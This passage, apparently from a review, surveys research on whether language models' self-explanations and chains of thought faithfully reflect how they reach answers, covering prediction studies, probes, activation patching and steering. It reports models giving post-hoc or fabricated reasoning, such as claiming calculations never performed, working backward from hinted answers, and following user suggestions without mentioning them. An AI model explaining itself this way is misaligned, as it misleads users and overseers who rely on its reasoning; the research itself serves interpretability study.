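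A second possibility, which is harder to exclude, is that GPT-5.2 has a general opinion that new employees are the most likely to leave. That opinion could shape both its predictions and its explanations, as common sense may have done with Jean Valjean's cereal. Researchers could check this by asking GPT-5.2 in a separate conversation why employees leave, then giving observers that general answer instead of the model's explanations. If the observers predicted equally well, the advantage would come from the model's opinions about employees rather than from insight into how it makes decisions.

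The comparison is also easier to pass than Song and colleagues' test against a close relative, because the alternative explanations all came from other model families. Qwen 3 14B, for example, might explain Qwen 3 32B's choices as well as the larger model does. The result does not establish the paper's conclusion that the explanations contain information nobody could derive from the model's behaviour, because the other models were not given any of that model's other answers. Someone who had studied a thousand of GPT-5.2's predictions might well have noticed how much tenure affected them.

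### Human readers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, report a second positive result, using multi-step yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. They made follow-up questions in seven ways, such as replacing a key term, changing "all" to "some", or having a language model write a variant. Explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 raised the observer's accuracy by about 30 points on average when the observer was a weaker language model, and by about 15 when it was a stronger one. Chains of thought and justifications written after the answer helped almost equally.

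Part of the 30 points may come from observers being more willing to guess when they see an explanation. They could decline to predict, and on one type of question the weaker observer scored only 40.5 percent without explanations, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Refusals therefore seem to have counted as errors, so an explanation could raise the score just by prompting a guess.

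The experiment also included 28 people, who had to guess every time. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement for people too, but a reader who becomes much more confident and hardly more accurate may be worse off, as Jacovi and Goldberg's judge would be. Some participants switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

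This result partly complements the one from the seven datasets. Here the language models tended to repeat the original answer too often, and explanations usually made them repeat it less, especially when it had been wrong. Explanations can therefore correct errors in either direction, and the more common error seems to depend on the questions and the observer.

### Saying in advance what a decision will turn on

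All these explanations concern an answer the model gives in the same reply. People deciding what to investigate first would want to know beforehand what the model's recommendation will depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict this. It defines a crux as a question that repeated runs of a model answer differently and whose answer may have changed the conclusion.

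In their cleaner experiment, GPT-5.4-nano forecast the winners of 59 college basketball games nine times each, using one of three scouting reports on each team for every forecast. The model then compared the forecasts two at a time and listed the factual questions on which they differed. Separately, it read all the scouting reports and listed the cruxes it expected. The researchers grouped questions that meant the same thing and counted how many groups included questions from both lists.

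The lists had little in common. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive, while one the forecasts actually disagreed about was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The overlap was smaller than it would have been if the researchers had pooled the entries and split them at random into two lists. This is a fairly high standard, because random lists differ only by chance, and any consistent difference in subject or level of detail would push the real lists below it. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model did worse than guessing.

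A consideration counts as a crux only if the forecasts differ on it. If every forecast of an airline's bankruptcy takes the same view of its cash reserves, then cash is not a crux, even if it settles the forecast every time. A model that listed cash in advance would get no credit for it, despite having identified something important. The experiment therefore shows that models are bad at predicting where their own runs will diverge, which is a narrower failing than not knowing what their decisions depend on. A second experiment, on 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, gave the same result but is less informative about self-knowledge, because a different model made the advance lists and saw only the question, while each forecast drew on its own web searches.

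Extracting the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better than asking for them in advance, but still missed many. Nine forecasts of a basketball game typically produced 28 distinct cruxes, and five of those forecasts together produced only 61 percent of them. A user who reads a single explanation sees the considerations from one run, and another run might have depended on different ones.

### An explanation or a proxy model

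Proxy models and explanations can both help predict what a language model will do next. Fitting a proxy model requires hundreds of the language model's choices and a fixed list of features that describes every case. An explanation requires only one case and can include factors nobody thought to list, but it seldom shows how much each factor counts. From "Short tenure is the strongest risk," a reader can guess how the language model's choice will change if tenure alone increases, but not if the employee also starts working overtime. A proxy model has a weight for each factor, so it can predict the effect of both changes together.

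Freedman and Toni's proxy models correctly predicted 80.4 percent of held-out choices, and observers who read explanations were right about 80 percent of the time for most of the models in the seven datasets. One figure comes from invented profiles with four attributes, and the other from pairs of real records and moral dilemmas. The models and the chances of guessing correctly also differed, so the similarity is a coincidence and the two figures cannot be ranked.

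A fairer comparison would use both tools on the same cases. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did something close to this with 1,204 pairs of reading-comprehension questions, each pair about one passage. They altered parts of the passage to find which sentences most affected a model's answer, then stated the result plainly, as in "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Naming the top sentence raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy as an observer by 10 to 17 points across three small open models. Justifications written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4 points, and chains of thought by 18 to 24.

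The outside measurement therefore helped prediction more than one kind of self-explanation but less than another. However, it describes how one answer depends on one passage, unlike a proxy model fitted to many choices. The chains of thought may also have helped more by giving information about the passage than by revealing how the model works. In one example, the chain of thought notes that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question asks when that office was founded. Any competent reader could have pointed out the omission. When the observer used Llama's chain of thought to predict the other two models' answers, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the 24.0-point gain for Llama itself.

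*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to directly comparing models' own explanations with a logistic regression fitted to their answers. It tested both on the same yes-or-no questions about topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas. Each question came from a template with five blanks, and the regression learned from 500 answered questions per template. For each prediction, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar of those questions and the model's answers, with or without the model's explanations. The regression and GPT-4 each predicted the probability that the model would say yes. They were scored by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probability is from the actual one, so lower is better. For example, predicting 50 percent when the true figure is 72 percent scores 0.10.

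| Method of prediction | Flan-Alpaca, 3B | Vicuna, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average answer | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 with ten answers | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with ten answers and explanations | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The regression did better for one model and the explanations did better for another, each by 0.01. On average, adding the explanations to the ten answers they accompanied did not improve predictions. A smaller trial with human observers also found no clear overall benefit.

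Several features of the design make it hard to conclude that the methods performed equally well. The regression was trained on fifty times as many answers, but Mills and colleagues had also selected templates that were difficult for a logistic regression. It used numerical summaries of the wording instead of named attributes, so a person could not interpret its weights. The two language models were also weak even by 2023 standards, and their explanations may have contained little useful information.

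A check with an artificial chooser that followed a known weighted sum of the five blanks supports that last suspicion. GPT-4 scored 0.54 when it saw only the chooser's answers, 0.30 with a vague description of which blanks mattered and in which direction, and 0.16 with the exact weights. The regression scored 0.35. GPT-4 could therefore use an accurate explanation well, and even a vague one let it beat the regression.

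The number of answers the observer already has may also explain why these explanations did not help and those in the seven datasets did. An observer who has seen one answer knows very little about the model, so an explanation of what mattered to its choice is useful. Ten answers to similar questions already provide much of the same information.

Nobody seems to have compared a current model's explanations with a proxy model built on named attributes, using the same cases. The records collected by Mayne and colleagues would allow this comparison, because each of the six tables describes every case by 8 to 13 fixed features and all 18 models answered many of the cases. A researcher could fit a regression to part of a model's answers and test it on the same follow-up questions the observers faced. Giving the observers the fitted weights first and then the explanation would be even more informative.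 Any further gain would have to come from information about the particular case that is in the explanation but not in the general weights.

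## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers check both proxy models and self-explanations against a model's answers, but those answers alone can't explain the error in the river example. When a model picks the wrong river despite giving the right lengths in reply to a direct question, there are at least three possible explanations. The network may not have retrieved the lengths while choosing. It may have retrieved them but not used them in the choice. Or the lengths may have counted in favour of the right river but been outweighed by fame and word order. The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring the activations.

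### Reading activations and replacing them

At every position in a prompt, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. A probe is usually a logistic regression like the proxy models, but its inputs are activations instead of the attributes of the options. A researcher could run a model on a thousand pairs of rivers, record the activations at the end of each question, and fit a probe to predict which river is longer. If the probe works on rivers it was not fitted to, the activations contained information about length.

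The model may still not have used that information. The researcher trains the probe on correct labels, so it can pick up any difference in the activations that correlates with length, even one that has no effect on later layers.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses a particular part of its internal activity to produce an answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves some of its activations, and inserts them while the model is processing another prompt. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues gave models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with its output for "21 + 17 =". If 158 then becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the component matters to the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related experiment in which Claude had to name the capital of the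 state that contains Dallas. Replacing the internal concept of Texas with that of California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, so the model had used the state as an intermediate step.

A patch that changes nothing is weaker evidence, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or in a form the patch missed.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when someone asked the model how it got 95, it instead described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

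Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people but had to develop its own way of adding. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices. However, Anthropic says its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the evidence that the parallel paths exist is stronger than the evidence that the model does no carrying.

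Nikankin and colleagues had found something similar about five months earlier in four open models, including Llama 3 8B. In that model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to produce most of the correct answers, and the researchers could match 91 percent of the most important neurons to simple numerical patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes every number in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, that leaves 31 candidates. Another neuron that favoured numbers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a few more such rules would single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Unlike fame or word order, these heuristics bear directly on the correct answer, so a model can rely on them and still be right for good reasons.

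A later paper, *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025), looked for carrying itself. Probes on Llama 3 8B detected with nearly perfect accuracy whether a sum involved a carry by layer 19 of 32. Yan interprets the model's layers as following an orderly process, closer to computation than to recall. But probes could also read the whole sum almost perfectly by layer 19, so the timing does not show that the model worked out the carries first and used them to get the sum. Carries can be inferred from the numbers and their sum, so a probe might detect them even if the model did not use them to add.

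Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to settle this by changing the carry in Olmo 3 7B, where probes could also read carries. Dalton chose pairs of problems in which switching a carry on or off should change exactly one digit of the answer, then swapped activations between them. Direct patching never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. A more flexible method, which learns which part of the activations to swap, succeeded in 1.6 percent of cases in an early version of the model and 12.5 percent in the final one. The model may not use carries the way the schoolbook method does, or it may spread them across the network in a form these swaps could not isolate.

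Carries seem to matter more when the model writes them down. In the final version of Olmo 3, blocking the network's access to the written carry steps disrupted what followed more than blocking access to randomly chosen steps did. Reasoning texts from that version also helped earlier versions answer correctly. "I carried the 1" may therefore be a fair description of a sum that a model works through in writing, though a poor one of a sum it does in one go.

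### Sorting texts backwards

The addition example shows that a model can misdescribe a method that works. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied a judgment that models get wrong even though their activations contain the relevant information. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock tested six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, trained only to continue text, and their post-trained assistant versions.

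The study scored each text by how much more probable the model made the answer "AI" than the answer "human". To measure *sensitivity*, Laubrock calculated how often a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Call this share A. The sensitivity is then

d′ = √2 × z(A)

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. If the model orders half the pairs correctly, d′ is 0. At 76 percent it is about 1, at 92 percent about 2, and below 50 percent it is negative.

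Probes separated the texts well. Their median sensitivity was 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries, which means they ordered from 83 to more than 99 percent of pairs correctly. The models' answers were mostly near chance or below it. The post-trained Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it ordered about 24 percent of the pairs correctly.

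Post-training lowered average sensitivity by 0.34 (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.56), from about 0.09 to −0.25. This is equivalent to a drop from roughly 52 percent of pairs in the right order to 43 percent. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, but only 8 of the 18 showed the fall with all three wordings of the question that Laubrock tried.

Sensitivity below chance cannot come from a leaning towards one answer, because sensitivity depends only on the order of the texts' AI scores. Suppose a model gives a human text an AI score of 0.2 and an AI text a score of −0.1. A strong tendency to answer "human" might lower both scores by 2, to −1.8 and −2.1. The model would then answer "human" both times, but the human text would still have the higher AI score. Ignorance cannot explain the result either, since scores unrelated to the truth would put about half the pairs in the right order. A model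 that reliably does worse must be responding to a real difference between the texts, but in the wrong direction.

In the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, but the AI messages in this set were less formal than the human ones. The rule might be reasonable for some other texts. A probe that Laubrock trained on newspaper segments also put the chat messages in the wrong order more often than not. Fame is similarly misleading as a cue for comparing chemical elements.

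Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes, so the probes may show only that the activations carried information about the words in the text. That is not enough to conclude that the models knew which texts were AI-written and answered otherwise. The probes had also learned from labelled examples, which the models had not seen. Laubrock therefore added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one base model's training. This raised its sensitivity to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 when the labels were random. On the chat messages it scored −0.58, because the features that identify an AI-written news story do not identify an AI-written chat message. Probes found almost no change in how the network represented the texts, so the training had changed how the model used that information.

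### Negated statements

The opposite happened when the models had to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In all six base models, probes at the end of the prompt perfectly separated true statements from false ones, giving a sensitivity of 4.54, the highest the test could register. Several of the models did far worse in their answers, and post-training mostly fixed this.

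| Model | Human or AI text: average change after post-training | Negated statements: base model's answers | Negated statements: post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.61 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.44 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.45 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.10 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.06 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

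The figures for the Gemma base models are less reliable, because those models seldom gave either of the two expected answers.

The Apertus base model was wrong more often than right, and it may have been using a shortcut. A probe trained on plain statements such as "Bokaro is in India" got the negated ones backwards, as if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. A model that followed the same signal would wrongly reject "Bokaro is not in China" because Bokaro and China do not match. Laubrock did not check statement by statement whether the model's answers followed this signal, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

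The training data may explain why post-training helped with one task and hurt the other. OLMo 2's data included 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true or false, and Apertus's included an estimated 2,300. A search of both datasets found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text, though it used fixed patterns and could have missed some.

To locate the change, Laubrock patched activations from the base model into the same model after the first stage of post-training, and the reverse. With the textbook summaries, swapping activations halfway through the network made almost no difference at the words of the text but transferred the whole change at the question that followed. By that depth, post-training had altered how the question drew on the text and left the text's own representation largely interchangeable between the two versions. The results for negated statements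 were less consistent. In OLMo 2, swapping only the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82 percent of the repair, so post-training had changed how that model encoded the statement itself.

### What it takes to override knowledge

Lehmann and colleagues concluded that heuristics override reasoning in small models. This assumes that the relevant knowledge was available when the model chose. The negated statements show that available knowledge can be overridden. Some models answered as if the word "not" were missing, even though the truth could be read from their activations at the position where the answer forms. The judges in Mukherjee and Sitaram's study may be another case, since their activations distinguished better answers from worse ones when their verdicts did not.

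But "override" suggests that the facts influence the model's answer and the heuristic influences it more. The results are equally consistent with a model that never learned to connect the information to this kind of question. In OLMo 2's base version, a probe could extract the truth in a form that the model's own later layers apparently could not use, so calling it "knowledge" is a stretch.

Many wrong answers probably also come from missing information. On a set of statements about miscellaneous facts, OLMo 2's base model scored 1.79 and the probe scored only 2.15. The activations held little that the answers had failed to use, so most of the errors probably occurred because the model lacked the facts.

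The same methods could test a model's choice between two rivers. A researcher would first use a probe to check whether the activations contain the rivers' relative lengths when the model chooses, then patch in activations from a pair in which the order of lengths is reversed but the order of fame is not. If the model's preference for the famous river weakened or strengthened but its choice stayed the same, fame would have outweighed the lengths. If the preference did not change, the model probably did not use the lengths, though the patch might have missed them.

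### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

A probe can also be fitted to predict the model's eventual answer. If it can do this from activations recorded before the chain of thought begins, the reasoning may be justifying an answer that was already settled. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of two-option question. They recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and used them to predict the answer that came after the reasoning. The table averages their results over the five models. The middle column uses the same measure as A above, so guessing would score 50 percent.

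| Task | Pairs the probe orders correctly | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 99.6% | +1.2 points |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 99.6% | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 91.0% | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 74.8% | +9.7 points |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly and the written reasoning hardly affected accuracy, so the reasoning probably did little to produce the answer. The answer was much less predictable on logical deduction, which Cox and colleagues attribute to the model working it out as it writes.

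One result does not fit this neatly. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logical deduction, where its accuracy rose from 65 to 90 percent. Yet the probe also predicted its answers best on that task before any reasoning, putting 88 percent of pairs in the right order. If the model had already worked out the answer, it should have done better when asked to answer immediately. The probe may instead have detected features of the question that tend to go with one answer, much as word frequencies were enough to identify AI-written texts.

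Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed at most 20 percent of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, but the result may understate how much the models depended on their reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction fell from 90 to 65 percent when it had to answer directly, which means that at least 27 percent of its correct answers became wrong. Each test had only 50 answers, so chance could explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. An answer can evidently be predictable in advance and still change when the reasoning text does.

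### Pushing a model towards the other answer

Researchers test whether the early signal affects the answer by adding it to the activations, a technique called *steering*. Cox and colleagues took the average difference between activations that preceded "yes" and those that preceded "no", and shifted the model's activations along it. This changed answers more often than equally large shifts in random directions. The reasoning usually changed to match, and sometimes included invented facts. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it had been steered towards.

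Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did the same with the decision whether to call an outside tool, which assistants make constantly. In Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B, a probe could predict the decision before the first word of reasoning, with scores above 90 percent on the same kind of measure. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time. At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen3 normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

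Both experiments show that the signal affects the decision. They are weaker evidence that the decision was final before the reasoning began, because both teams kept pushing while the model wrote its reasoning. The push could have changed the reasoning, which could then have changed the answer. Qwen3's results suggest this may have happened, since the strongest push changed 26 to 62 percent of its decisions when it reasoned first and only 18 to 29 percent when it did not. A push applied only before the first word would better test whether the model had already decided.

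Backward reasoning also occurs without steering. When Anthropic gave Claude a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes found intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers did find the intermediate step that Claude described.

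### Where the reasoning changes the answer

Larger models show the same split between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science problems. At each stage of the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer, and by asking another model to judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

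On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before a reader could tell the model's answer from the text. On the science problems, all three began near chance and improved together, at least in DeepSeek-R1. The difference between the two sets of questions was smaller in GPT-OSS, where the probe and the reader improved at noticeably different rates even on the hard questions. The results also depended on model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to the recall questions were barely predictable at first and became clear only in the second half of its reasoning.

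Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but the text does not reveal it. The word may not fit some of these texts. A model that leans towards an answer from the start can have good reason to check the other options. The outside reader was also allowed to decline to guess, so it scored low until the text named an answer. However, the checking seldom changed much. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident kept 97 percent of its accuracy on the recall questions and cut the text by 68 percent.

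Some reasoning does change the model's answer. When asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the Python 2 answer. Partway through, the text noted the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction switched at about the same point. Boppana and colleagues report that such moments of doubt or realisation occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the internal prediction shifts a lot. By their counts, however, these moments made up 2.0 percent of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5 percent in the others, so a "wait" in the text is a sign of real uncertainty but not a reliable one.

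The number of steps a question needs does not perfectly predict when a model has its answer ready. In *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma 3 4B was asked for the capital of a country it first had to identify. "Canberra" was the top-ranked word in its activations at the question mark, before it had written "Australia". By contrast, *From Perception to Integration* (2026) found no consistently readable answer before reasoning in vision-language models, which answer questions about images, when the task combined several steps.

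The difference matters most when a surface cue pulls the model towards a wrong answer. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used questions that the Tulu model could answer correctly and added a user's remark suggesting a wrong answer. On arithmetic questions, the final version of the model followed the suggestion 90 percent of the time when it answered at once and 1 percent of the time when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, reasoning first reduced the rate only from 96 to 65 percent. The model can work out an arithmetic answer step by step, but a paragraph of reasoning doesn't make a remembered fact any easier to verify. Across this and a related family of models, 109 of the reasoning texts on knowledge questions ended in the suggested answer. A keyword search, followed by a reading of the matches, found none that mentioned the suggestion.
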